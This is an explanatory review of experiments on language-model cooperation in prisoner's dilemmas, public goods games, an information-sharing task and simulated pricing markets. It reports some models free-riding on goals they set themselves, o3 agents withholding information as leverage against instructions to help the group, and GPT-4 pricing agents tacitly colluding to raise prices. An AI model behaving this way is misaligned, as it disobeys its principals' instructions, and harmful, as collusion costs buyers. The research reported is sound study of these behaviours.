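Dal Bó's one-round game is the same as his game that continued with probability 0, so it makes sense that people cooperated at almost the same rate in both. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated 37.5% of the time in the one-round game and 100% of the time in the other. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the mention of future rounds prompted the model to cooperate, even though there would never be any.

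Small changes in presentation can matter even more. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested four models in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, repeating each condition 30 times. Every prompt described the player as strategic and keen to maximize its own payoff, but the description was formatted as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, they cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the list than with the paragraph. The largest gap between formats was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only about 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

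GPT-5.2 behaved just as erratically against a script that always cooperated, earning 2.00 points more per round with the table than with the paragraph. Against this script, defecting earns 5 points a round and cooperating earns 3, so GPT-5.2 must have defected in every round with the table and cooperated in every round with the paragraph.

In Zheng and colleagues' results, only one of the 36 gaps between a model and people is larger than 76 points. For a model as sensitive as GPT-5.2, the layout of the prompt could easily determine whether it cooperates more or less than people do. Ye and colleagues had no human participants, so their results don't show which layout gives the fairest comparison. Even giving a model the same instructions as the volunteers doesn't solve the problem, as Claude 3.5's behaviour shows.

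Ye and colleagues also found that calling the options "cooperate fairly" and "exploit" raised cooperation compared with the standard labels. Presenting the history of play as a table or a story, with or without summary statistics, had little effect, usually less than 10 percentage points.

The length of the history mattered more for Llama 2, an older model. Fontana and colleagues had it play against a partner that always defected. When they showed it only the last ten rounds, it kept defecting. When they showed it the full history, it gradually returned to cooperating, and cooperated fully after about round 50. Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 each behaved the same way with either history.

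In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) multiplied the payoffs by 0.1, 1 and 10 and ran 40 games of ten rounds in each setting. GPT-4o defected more as the stakes shrank, while Mistral Large defected more as they grew, so the choice of stakes could change which of the two appears less cooperative. In theory, the size of the payoffs shouldn't matter, because multiplying them all by the same number doesn't change which option is better.

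Models' cooperation also varied with the language of the game. Huynh and colleagues ran the games in English and Vietnamese, and gave each agent a cooperative or selfish personality. When both agents had the cooperative personality, GPT-4o and Mistral Large still strongly favoured defection in Vietnamese. In a further analysis, the researchers sorted the play of four models into standard strategies. Constant defection was most common in Arabic, followed by Vietnamese. This study had no human participants either, so it doesn't show whether Vietnamese speakers would also defect more than English speakers.

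### Defection by mistake

A model that misunderstands the payoffs may defect even if it has no tendency to favour itself. Huynh and colleagues think this happened to Claude 3.5 Haiku when it played in Vietnamese for the smallest stakes. It seemed to misread the size of the numbers and to raise its penalties instead of lowering them.

Their explanation is plausible but hard to check. The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma with the paper's labels only if the numbers are penalties, so that lower is better, but the methods section ranks them as rewards. In the main version, two players who choose option A get 6 each, and two who choose option B get 2 each. If they choose differently, the player who chose A gets 0 and the player who chose B gets 10. If these numbers are penalties, A is defection. A model that mistook them for rewards would prefer B, because 10 is more than 6 and 2 is more than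 0, and the researchers would have counted that choice as cooperation.

The paper's table for the smallest stakes swaps the two unequal outcomes. With those numbers, the same mistake would lead a model to choose A, as Huynh and colleagues suggest. But B would then be better for each player whatever the other did, and better for both together, so the game would not be a dilemma. The swap may be only a printing error, but if the prompts also contained it, Claude's choices in that condition don't show how cooperative it is.

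If a model misunderstands the rules, that is a good reason not to read its defections as selfish, so asking it about them is a simple precaution. Fontana and colleagues quizzed their models on the payoffs, the history and the running score, and the models mostly scored 80–100%. Llama 2 did much worse at counting points and past choices with an earlier version of the prompt that left out the running totals. A model that answers correctly may still play poorly.

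The scoring can also count unreadable replies as defections. Ye and colleagues' program did this when a model's reply was still unreadable after one retry. Gao and Raffo's program avoided this bias by repeating the question until it got a valid answer.

### The human rate moves too

In the experiments above, people's cooperation rate ranged from 9.2%, when no further round could follow, to 56.1%, when they kept one partner for 100 rounds. A model that cooperated 30% of the time would cooperate about three times as often as people in the first setting and about half as often in the second.

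How often people cooperate also depends on who they think they are playing. In an experiment with 346 students at Jaume I University in Spain, people cooperated less when they knew their partner was a program. Teo's review lists a related 2025 experiment by Barak and Costa-Gomes, which used a guessing game where theory predicts that players will choose low numbers. People chose significantly lower numbers against language models than against other people.

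The human cooperation rates that Zheng, Gao and Ferraz de Arruda and their colleagues used all come from people playing with other people. They are a poor guide to games between a person and an AI agent, because people who know they are playing with an AI may cooperate less from the start. An agent that cooperates less than people do with each other could still cooperate at least as much as its human partner.

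## When do models contribute less to a group than people do?

Several reasoning models from 2024 and early 2025 contribute much less to a group than people usually do. Models that answer without reasoning tend to contribute more, although some still contribute less than people do. Tests of newer models only partly support the idea that reasoning makes a model selfish.

### The public goods game

In a public goods game, each player decides how much of their money to put into a common project. The experimenter multiplies the contributions and shares the result equally among all players, including free-riders, who contribute nothing.

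Suppose four players hold 100 points each, and the pot they contribute to is doubled and split equally among them. If all four contribute everything, the pot grows from 400 to 800 and each player ends with 200. If one player keeps their 100 and the other three contribute everything, the pot grows from 300 to 600 and each player receives 150, so the free-rider ends with 250 and the others with 150. The table shows how many points a player ends with, depending on what the others do.

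| Other players who contribute | Player contributes | Player keeps the points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 200 | 250 |
| 2 | 150 | 200 |
| 1 | 100 | 150 |
| 0 | 50 | 100 |

A player always ends with 50 more points by keeping their points than by contributing them, because they get back only half of what they put in. In the Nash equilibrium nobody contributes, and everyone ends with 100 points instead of the 200 they would have if everyone contributed. The same conflict between individual and group interest arises whenever the multiplier is above 1 but below the number of players.

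People contribute far more than the equilibrium predicts. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* cites a meta-analysis in which people gave 37.7% of their money on average. The rate can be higher when the choice is all or nothing. In *Cooperation in the Age of COVID-19* (2020), Mellacher tested this with four classes of economics students in Austria. Each student could keep a point that counted towards their grade or invest it, which earned every player 0.1 or 0.2 points. Between 67% and 76% invested in the two classes before the pandemic, and 71% did in March 2020. Only 43% invested in October 2020, but that was six students in a class of just 14.

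### Reasoning before choosing

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o play the four-player game above, choosing between contributing all 100 points and keeping them. GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 separate single-round trials. When Li and Shirado made it write out five or six reasoning steps before choosing, its cooperation rate fell by about 60%. Adding more steps didn't bring the rate back up, and with 15 steps it was 33%. Asking GPT-4o to reflect on its first answer and respond again cut cooperation by 57.7%, to roughly 40%.

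The prompt described how GPT-4o would earn points but did not instruct it to earn as many as possible, an aim GPT-4o adopted on its own. In one trial with five steps, it compared the consequences of contributing and not contributing, and its last step was to consider uncertainty and protect its own interest.

Li and Shirado also compared four models that don't reason at length to reasoning models from the same developers, again with 100 trials each. The table shows how often each model contributed in the public goods game and how much of its money it gave away in the dictator game.

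| Without reasoning | With reasoning | Contributed to the group | Share given as dictator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | o1 | 96% → 20% | 50% → 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 100% → 2% | 47% → 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | 23% → 0% | 49% → 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 99% → 93% | 41% → 32% |

The study had no human players, so these comparisons use the human figures above. Gemini Thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and o1 contributed less than people, and so did DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason at length. Claude contributed more than people in both modes.

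In the dictator game, however, all four reasoning models gave about as much as people do (28–30%) or more. This is surprising for models that seem selfish in a group, since a dictator gets nothing back for giving. One reason may be that a dictator can give away part of the money, whereas players in the group game had to contribute all of it or none. A model inclined to give 30% might therefore contribute nothing in the group game.

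Claude provides the cleanest comparison because both figures come from the same model, with thinking mode off and on. Thinking lowered its contribution rate by only 6 points. Each of the other pairs consists of two separate models. Li and Shirado assume that the models in a pair share much of their training because their developers released them close together, but the reasoning models also had extra training in how to reason. That training, rather than thinking before each choice, might have changed their behavior. GPT-4o's results show that thinking alone can have a large effect, at least on that model.

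### One free-rider among contributors

Li and Shirado tested how reasoning models affect the others in a group by forming groups of four with every possible mix of GPT-4o and o1. They ran each mix 100 times, with ten rounds per run.

All-GPT-4o groups kept contributing at a very high rate, while all-o1 groups contributed about 20% of the time throughout. The GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average and the o1 groups 740. These figures fit the amount a whole group gained on top of the 4,000 points its members received, which could be at most another 4,000. They can't be one player's total, because a player who kept 100 points in every round would have 1,000. If they are group gains, the GPT-4o groups earned 98% of the possible gain and the o1 groups less than a fifth.

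In groups with two of each model, GPT-4o's contributions started at 95% and o1's at 20%. GPT-4o then contributed less as the game went on and o1 contributed more, until the group settled below 50%. o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on its contributions. But groups with more copies of o1 earned less overall, so o1 also earned less when more of its partners were o1.

GPT-4o's decline resembles that of people, who typically start out fairly generous in repeated public goods games and contribute less over time. Many people are conditional cooperators, who contribute as long as others do. A 2001 experiment that Mellacher summarizes classed about 30% of participants as pure free-riders. If that share is typical, about three in four random groups of four people contain at least one free-rider, so the mixed groups are closer to an ordinary human group than the all-GPT-4o groups are.

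The setup probably made o1 look less cooperative than it would in some other games. The prompt said only that future interactions were uncertain, which gave o1 little reason to build goodwill with its partners. Li and Shirado also kept the stakes small because o1 had contributed more in trial runs when it had more points to spend.

### Groups that can punish

People often limit free-riding by punishing it. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, tested whether models do the same, using a game adapted from Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach's 2006 experiment with people.

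Seven copies of a model played a game for 15 rounds. At the start of each round, every copy chose between a group whose members could reward and punish each other and one whose members could not. It then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute to its group, and the game multiplied contributions by 1.6. A member of the punishing group could spend a token to give another member one token or take three away.

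If all seven players are in the same group, a contributor gets back 0.23 tokens for each token contributed, compared with 0.5 in Li and Shirado's game. A player who contributes nothing instead of all 20 tokens therefore ends up about 15 tokens ahead. If each of the other six spends one token on punishment, the free-rider loses 18 tokens, more than they gained by not contributing. But punishers have to spend their own tokens, so selfish players would leave the punishing to someone else.

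The table compares the models with the human figures that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues took from the 2006 experiment. They counted a player as a free-rider in any round where it contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

| Player | Average contribution (of 20) | Free-riders | Chose the punishing group | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (2006) | 18.3 | not reported | 92.9% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
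| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% | 58.9% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98.5% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 12.6 | 29.5% | 70.5% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 0% | 100% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 7.2% | 42.9% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51.4% | 47.6% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69.3% | 28.0% | 0.60 |

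In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' data, Llama was the only one of the four models without reasoning that cooperated about as well as people. The other three contributed about 14 or 15 tokens, well below the human average, and the reasoning models contributed even less. The paper nevertheless concludes that the models without reasoning cooperate about as well as people. None of those four ever met the 5-token rule for free-riding, whereas o1-mini did so more than two-thirds of the time.

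The human figures may overstate how cooperative people were. The 92.9% comes from the final rounds, after most people had moved to the punishing group, while the models' figures cover the whole game. The average of 18.3 is meant to cover all rounds, but it is surprisingly high given that people at first preferred the group without punishment, and it may leave out some of the people who chose that group. o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort each ran only once, so their figures are rough.

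People punished more often than they rewarded, and every model did the opposite. Llama contributed as much as people while hardly punishing, which worked because it was playing with copies of itself that were equally willing to contribute. It's less clear how well this would work with a determined free-rider in the group.

o3-mini at high effort punished more, relative to its rewards, than any other model. It earned 37 tokens a round, compared with 52 if everyone had contributed fully and 40 if nobody had contributed, rewarded or punished. Since its contributions alone should have lifted it above 40, punishment probably wiped out the gains.

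### The reasons the models gave

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues asked the models to justify each decision and had GPT-4o sort the justifications into types. Models whose cooperation grew over the game gave cooperative arguments 63 percentage points more often than models whose cooperation collapsed, a pattern clearest in o1-mini. Those whose cooperation collapsed cited the Nash equilibrium 32 points more often and the benefits of free-riding 28 points more often. They also more often gave simplicity as a reason for choosing a group.

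In one round, o1-mini wrote that its group couldn't punish anyone, that others usually gave around 10 tokens, and that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". As in Li and Shirado's experiment, the prompt hadn't told the model to maximize its own payoff.

Llama gave a very different reason for contributing all 20 of its tokens, which was that this would maximize the project's earnings and therefore its own payoff. Taken literally, that is a mistake, because 20 tokens return fewer than 5 to the contributor in a group of seven. Llama's explanation also mentioned hoped-for rewards from other members, which could have made up some of the difference. Still, its generosity seems to result partly from bad arithmetic. The same may be true of people, since in a 1995 experiment that Mellacher describes, about half of the observed cooperation was attributed to confusion about the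 payoffs. As with GPT-4's mistake in Guo's experiment, correcting this one would make a model look less cooperative.

These justifications match the models' behavior but may not be what produced it, because a model can write a plausible reason for a decision it would have made anyway. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also changed the numbers in the game and told it as a story for Llama and o1-mini, and the contrast between the two models largely remained.

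### Does thinking lead to the textbook answer?

A natural explanation for this is that a model that reasons will find the textbook argument for keeping the money, while one that answers at once is more likely to default to the helpful manner its developers trained into it. Li and Shirado favor a similar explanation. They also speculate that reasoning techniques carry over a competitive outlook from earlier programs that researchers built to win at poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. That seems doubtful, given how little extended thinking changed Claude's contributions.

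People can know the textbook argument for free-riding and still contribute. Mellacher's students learned about the game and its Nash equilibrium in the lecture just before they played, but in three of the four classes most of them still invested. The argument justifies keeping the money only if the player's own payoff is all that matters, an assumption GPT-4o and o1-mini added themselves.

The results for o3-mini also fit the explanation badly. Its average contribution should have fallen as reasoning effort increased, but it rose from 9.3 tokens at low effort to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. The last figure comes from a single run with many free-riders, so it isn't strong evidence that more reasoning increases contributions.

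Li and Shirado took their title from a 2012 study by Rand, Greene and Nowak. In that study, people who decided faster in a public goods game were more likely to contribute. Rand and colleagues concluded that people cooperate by intuition and become more selfish when they reflect. If so, reasoning models might be reproducing a human tendency.

The human evidence is too weak to support this. Generous people might decide faster anyway, so a proper test has to hurry some people and delay others at random. Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, combined results from 21 laboratories that repeated one of the 2012 experiments in this way. Hurried participants contributed 0.4 percentage points less than delayed ones, which is essentially no difference. They contributed about 10 points more only when the researchers excluded everyone who had broken the time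 limits, including about two-thirds of the hurried group. The people who answered in time were probably different to begin with. Earlier experiments by Tinghög and colleagues (2013) also found no effect. Rand's own 2016 review of the evidence still supported the original idea, but Capraro and Cococcioni reported that year that extreme time pressure made people more selfish.

Comparing o1 with GPT-4o has the same weakness as comparing fast and slow people, because the two models differ in more than how long they think. Li and Shirado avoid this problem in the experiment where they set the number of steps for GPT-4o. The effect in that experiment is also far larger than any in the human studies, so it is convincing without the human parallel.

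### Newer reasoning models

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) suggests that thinking by itself usually makes little difference to how much models cooperate. It reports average cooperation across ten games, three of them public goods games, and includes three comparisons of models with and without thinking.

| Model | Without thinking | With thinking |
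|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8% | 39.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5% | 26.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 31.0% | 36.6% |

The differences are small, and DeepSeek's is in the opposite direction from the one Li and Shirado found. DeepSeek-R1 never contributed in their one-round game, but here most games lasted ten rounds and the prompt showed the full history of play. The averages mix different kinds of games, so they aren't directly comparable with the 37.7% that people contribute in public goods games.

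The choice of model affected cooperation much more than the thinking mode did. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time, GPT-5 Mini 6.3% and GPT-5 Nano 1.5%. The two GPT-5 models probably cooperated less than people would have in the same ten games, though nobody has run all ten with people. The figure for Opus 4.6 is less precise than the others because the study ran each of that model's match-ups only once.

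de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, compared older models (Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) with newer reasoning models (Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2) in a 20-round prisoner's dilemma. They reused the instructions from an earlier experiment with people and included its data in their analysis. Among the older models, Claude 3.5 cooperated the most, at 56.8%, and GPT-4o the least, at 42.9%. People seem to have come somewhere in between.

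De Melo and colleagues also had the models play a "harmony game", in which cooperating gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does, so even a selfish player should cooperate. The newer models cooperated almost every time, whereas the older ones often failed to. Better reasoning was therefore associated with more cooperation in this game. In the last round of the prisoner's dilemma, some of the newer models kept cooperating and others systematically defected. The researchers point out that the two generations also differ in size, training data and safety training, so the differences can't be attributed to reasoning alone.

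Other experiments suggest that reasoning models cooperate when they have something to gain from it. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), agents could gossip about how others had behaved, which gave them a reputation to protect. Agents generally cooperated more when future rounds counted for more, especially the reasoning models. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) reports that reasoning models never cooperated when they couldn't exchange messages and coordinated perfectly when they could.

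Cooperation can also collapse even when a model doesn't reason before acting. In one game in *The Memory Curse* (2026), the open model GPT-OSS-20B played with its reasoning switched off. It cooperated 87% of the time when it saw no history and 25% of the time when it saw the last 80 rounds. Gemma 3 12B cooperated in nearly every round however much history it saw.

The best explanation is that reasoning makes a model better at pursuing whatever it takes its goal to be. If it assumes that it should maximize its own points, reasoning will lead it to free-ride in a one-round game and to cooperate when a good reputation would earn it more points. If its training has given it a stronger preference for helping the group, as may be the case with Claude, reasoning changes its behavior much less. This is a guess, because none of these studies varied only a model's training.

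### When helping is free

In a public goods game, a free-rider gains by not contributing. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) instead tested whether agents help each other when they lose nothing by helping and have been instructed to help. This help is prosocial, but it isn't cooperation in the strict sense because the helper gives nothing up.

Ten copies of a model worked together as agents for 20 rounds. Each agent held some of 100 pieces of information and always had two tasks to finish, each needing four particular pieces. A public directory showed who held what. On its turn, an agent could request pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks as often as it liked. Agents kept the pieces they sent. Each finished task earned $10,000 for the agent that submitted it, but every agent had instructions to cooperate to maximize the revenue of the whole system.

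The best policy is for agents to request everything they need, send whatever others ask for and submit each task as soon as it is ready. A simple script that did this completed 204 tasks. Groups of o3 agents completed 34, or 17% of the script's total, while groups of the less capable o3-mini reached 50%.

A low score could mean that the agents were unwilling to help or that they were bad at the job, for instance forgetting to ask for a piece or to submit a finished task. To distinguish between these explanations, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the communication at a time.

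- When a program made all the requests, the agents only had to answer them. A low score then suggests that they were withholding information or delaying it.
- When a program answered all the requests, the agents only had to ask for the right pieces and submit their tasks. A low score then suggests incompetence.

The table gives the number of completed tasks as a percentage of the script's total.

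| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 |

o3 did almost perfectly when it could count on getting answers, so it clearly understood the task. Its groups failed because the agents didn't send each other what they needed. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the opposite problem: it answered requests well but was poor at asking and submitting.

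o3-mini is harder to explain. In the normal game it answered 95% of the requests it received, yet its score fell from 50% to 17% when the program took over the asking. If unwillingness were its only problem, automatic requests shouldn't have made things worse. The program asked every listed holder for every missing piece, so the agents may have had more requests than they could handle, or each may have left the answer to another holder. A low score with automatic requests is therefore weaker evidence of unwillingness than Yadav and colleagues suggest.

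For o3, the private notes that agents wrote before acting provide better evidence. About 39% of o3's notes contained explicit plans to withhold information or use it as leverage, compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent described a piece of information as "a great bargaining chip". GPT-5 mini also wrote about trades and swaps, although nothing in the game required trading. Holding out for a swap goes against an instruction to maximize the group's revenue, though it might make sense for an agent whose partners all do the same.

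Yadav and colleagues tried three remedies:

- **Spelling out the policy.** Telling agents exactly when to request, send and submit doubled GPT-5 mini's output and raised DeepSeek-R1's by 78% and o3's by 83%.
- **Paying for help.** A bonus of $1,000 for each piece sent nearly tripled o3's output, to about half of the script's total. GPT-5 mini improved by 75%.
- **Hiding other agents' earnings.** Removing these figures, along with public messages and the agents' own earlier notes, more than doubled GPT-4.1 mini's output, though only to about 12% of the script's total. Claude Sonnet 4 did 15% worse, perhaps because it had used the information to coordinate.

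Yadav and colleagues describe clear instructions as the remedy for incompetence and payment as the remedy for unwillingness. This fits the results for o3, which gained most from payment. It fits GPT-5 mini less well, because that model had looked unwilling when its requests were automatic but gained more from clear instructions than from payment. It may have failed to share partly from misinterpreting the instructions, which meant for it to share on request.

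More capable models were not more helpful overall, but a study of only eight models could easily miss a moderate relationship in either direction. The study also gives little support to the idea that reasoning makes models unhelpful, since the highest-scoring model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, is a reasoning model.

The study had no human control group. Its only benchmark was the script, which never misses a request or fails to submit a task. Ten people working under the same rules would probably also have fallen short of it. o3's 17% is good evidence that it didn't follow its instructions, but it doesn't show that o3 is less helpful than a person.

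## Do AI pricing agents keep prices high without being told to?

When two language model agents act as competing sellers and are told only to maximize profit, they tend to settle on prices well above what competition should produce. The size of the gap depends on the model, the wording of the prompt, the number of sellers and what each agent can see of its rivals' prices.

Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement or communication. The language model experiments described below had no human sellers, so the human comparison has to come from separate laboratory markets.

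### Two GPT-4 agents in one market

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024, last updated August 2026) had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for two competing firms. Each run lasted 300 periods. In each period, the agents chose prices simultaneously, then saw both prices and their own sales and profit. The agents couldn't message each other, unlike those in some business simulations, which agreed on prices by email. The prompt included the cost of making a unit, but not how demand worked or that the competitor was a program. Because GPT-4 has no memory between calls, each prompt also included the last 100 periods of market data and the agent's notes to itself from the previous period.

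Demand followed a formula that economists often use for products that are similar but not identical. With the currency scale set to 1, a seller that charges a price *p* has a weight of

*w* = exp((2 − *p*) / 0.25)

where 2 stands for the quality of the product and 0.25 for how different the two products are. Buyers can also buy nothing, which has a weight of 1. Seller A's sales are then

100 × *w*(A) / (*w*(A) + *w*(B) + 1)

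and its profit is its sales times (*p* − 1), since each unit costs 1 to make.

If both sellers charge 1.47, each has a weight of about 8.2, sells 47 units and earns 22.3. This is the one-round Nash equilibrium, or competitive price. If both charge 1.92, each sells only 36 units but earns 33.7. This price maximizes their combined profit, so a monopolist that owned both firms would choose it. The table shows how the formula gives one seller's profit at these two prices and at one in between.

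| Seller's own price | Rival charges 1.47 | Rival charges 1.66 | Rival charges 1.92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 22.3 | 29.7 | 36.8 |
| 1.66 | 19.5 | 29.3 | 41.2 |
| 1.92 | 11.8 | 20.1 | 33.7 |

The sellers face a prisoner's dilemma. When both charge 1.92, either can raise its profit from 33.7 to 41.2 by cutting its price to 1.66, which leaves the other with 20.1. If they could choose only 1.47 or 1.92, each would earn more at 1.47 whatever the other charged, but both would earn more if both charged 1.92 than if both charged 1.47.

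Buyers do worst when the sellers cooperate to keep prices high. At a price of 1.92, the two firms sell 73 units between them, compared with 94 at 1.47. By the standard measure of consumer surplus for this kind of demand, buyers lose about 39 per period at the higher price while the two sellers together gain about 23, so the cooperation causes a net loss.

The repetition makes high prices possible. Suppose each seller would respond to any undercutting by charging 1.47 for good. A selfish seller then does at least as well by staying at 1.92 as by undercutting if it values the next period's profit at least 39% as much as this period's. An agent told to maximize long-run profit should easily meet that condition.

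### Two prompts and two price levels

Fish and colleagues compared two prompts, P1 and P2. Both made long-run profit the agent's top priority and encouraged it to try different strategies. P1 added the instruction "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". P2 suggested risky or aggressive experiments and included the statement "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Neither prompt mentioned cooperating with the competitor or retaliating against it.

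Each prompt was run 21 times, and prices were measured over the last 50 periods. With P2, the average price was 1.69, a little under halfway from the competitive price to the monopoly price. Sellers earned 28.6 on average, compared with 22.3 under competition. With P1, prices were substantially higher, exceeding the monopoly level in some runs, and profits were close to the monopoly maximum.

Nobody had told P1 agents that lower prices sell more, but when Fish and colleagues asked them about this directly, they consistently gave the right answer. Ignorance therefore doesn't seem to explain why they charged more. The prompts seem to differ in what they bring to the agent's attention. This is a problem for a firm that wants to avoid collusion, because nothing in P1 looks suspicious.

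When a P1 agent competed against a P2 agent, both still charged more than the competitive price. The P1 agent charged the higher price, but the P2 agent earned more. Prices also stayed high under random changes in demand and with a difference in quality between the products.

In another experiment, Fish and colleagues found that collusion depended almost entirely on the prompt's wording. Two agents bid repeatedly for an item worth the same to both, with the higher bidder paying its own bid. Competition should push both bids up to the item's full value. Agents kept an average of 11.5% of the value as profit when they were told in the prompt that lower bids mean lower payments. When they were told instead that higher bids win more often, they kept only 0.6%, so they hardly colluded.

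### Do the agents fear a price war?

GPT-4's notes to itself offer some clues to its behaviour. Only 239 of their 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war. Fish and colleagues compared the meaning of those 239 with reference phrases and classed 221 as expressing a wish to avoid one. About 60% of the 221 came from P1 agents.

A model's notes may not reflect what drives its choices, so Fish and colleagues tested whether worrying about price wars changes the prices agents set. They rewound each run to a point between periods 2 and 13, erased one agent's notes, and replaced its plans with a single sentence from a P1 agent's plans, such as a warning to avoid drastic price cuts because they might start a price war. The agent then chose a price. Over 3,024 such trials, agents charged 0.039 more on average than in the original run.

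The content of the planted sentences matters. When Fish and colleagues erased the same notes but planted sentences about undercutting, prices fell by 0.038, so erasing the notes does not by itself explain the price increase. The planted worry about price wars had a larger effect on P2 agents (0.058) than on P1 agents (0.020), perhaps because P1 agents were already cautious about cutting prices.

These effects are small compared with the 0.45 gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. The trials measured only one price after one planted sentence, and a worry that persisted for hundreds of periods could have a larger effect. But the trials don't show that fear of a price war is the main reason for the high prices.

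Fish and colleagues also checked whether agents punished price cuts. Using periods 101 to 300, they estimated how an agent's price depended on its own previous price and its rival's. If the rival had charged 0.10 less in the previous period, a P1 agent charged about 0.01 less and a P2 agent about 0.002 less. Each agent's price tended to stay near its previous level, so a response faded over several periods. They describe these results as consistent with a reward-and-punishment scheme that is stronger for P1.

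Agents respond to a rival's price cut by lowering their own prices, as punishment would require, but only slightly. Suppose one seller cut its price from 1.92 to 1.66 and kept it there. On the P1 estimates, its rival would lower its price by about 0.03 in the next period and about 0.05 in the long run. The first seller would still earn about 39 per period, well above the 33.7 it earned before. A large cut might provoke a stronger reaction than these estimates suggest, because they come from ordinary price movements. Still, if agents avoided undercutting because they feared retaliation, they seem to have overestimated it.

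### Newer and cheaper models

In February 2026, about two years after the original runs, Fish and colleagues repeated the P1 experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, set to reason at length before each choice. Across 21 runs, the average price was 1.79 and the median was 1.72. They describe the average as about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices, but 1.79 is about 70% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. The median is closer to halfway.

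Better reasoning therefore didn't bring prices down to the competitive level, but the agents weren't especially good at colluding either. Two sellers that both charged 1.79 would earn about 32.5 each, but GPT-5.2's sellers earned 27.2 on average, so in some runs they must have charged quite different prices or gone above the monopoly price.

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, independently replicated only part of this result, using the same market and prompts with a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3.1. P1 again produced higher prices than P2. About three-quarters of the P1 runs ended above the competitive price, though only about 5% ended above the monopoly price. The average price with P2 was below the competitive price, so P2 no longer produced high prices.

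### More sellers

With more sellers, each one gains more by undercutting, because it can take customers from several rivals at once. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested this in the same market with copies of a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, a small open reasoning model. Their prompt gave the agents a discount factor of 0.95, meaning profit one period later counts for 95% as much. They ran each market size ten times, for up to 1,000 periods.

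Keppo and colleagues report price rises of 22% with two sellers, 36% with three, 11% with four and 3% with five. They measure all four against 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, but the competitive price falls as sellers join the market, and the monopoly price rises. The table shows both prices, recalculated from the demand formula for each number of sellers.

| Sellers | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Price agents charged | Rise over 1.47 | Rise over competitive price |
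|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 1.80 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 36% | 46% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 1.63 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 1.51 | 3% | 15% |

Prices fall sharply after the third seller, as theory predicts, but five sellers still charged about 15% more than they would have under full competition. That figure is an underestimate because the five sellers' prices never settled, and Keppo and colleagues used the lowest price that any of them charged in the last period. They conclude that collusion fails to emerge with five sellers. This is true if collusion means a stable common price, but prices still stayed high.

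The three-seller result is the strangest, because adding a competitor raised the price, and the agents settled on exactly the monopoly price of 2.00. They may have found it by experimenting, or they may have converged on it because a round number is easy to match. Testing a market with a monopoly price of, say, 2.17 would help to tell these explanations apart.

Other studies found high prices in larger markets too. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, Deshpande and Jacobson (2026) had agents choose how much to produce, with the market price falling as total output rose. Each firm could also invest to lower its costs. In markets with several firms of different sizes, medium and large firms consistently produced less than the Nash equilibrium amount, which kept prices up, while small firms produced about that amount or more. Profits were generally above equilibrium levels. The highest prices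 were double the equilibrium price according to the paper's introduction, but triple (200% above it) according to the abstract.

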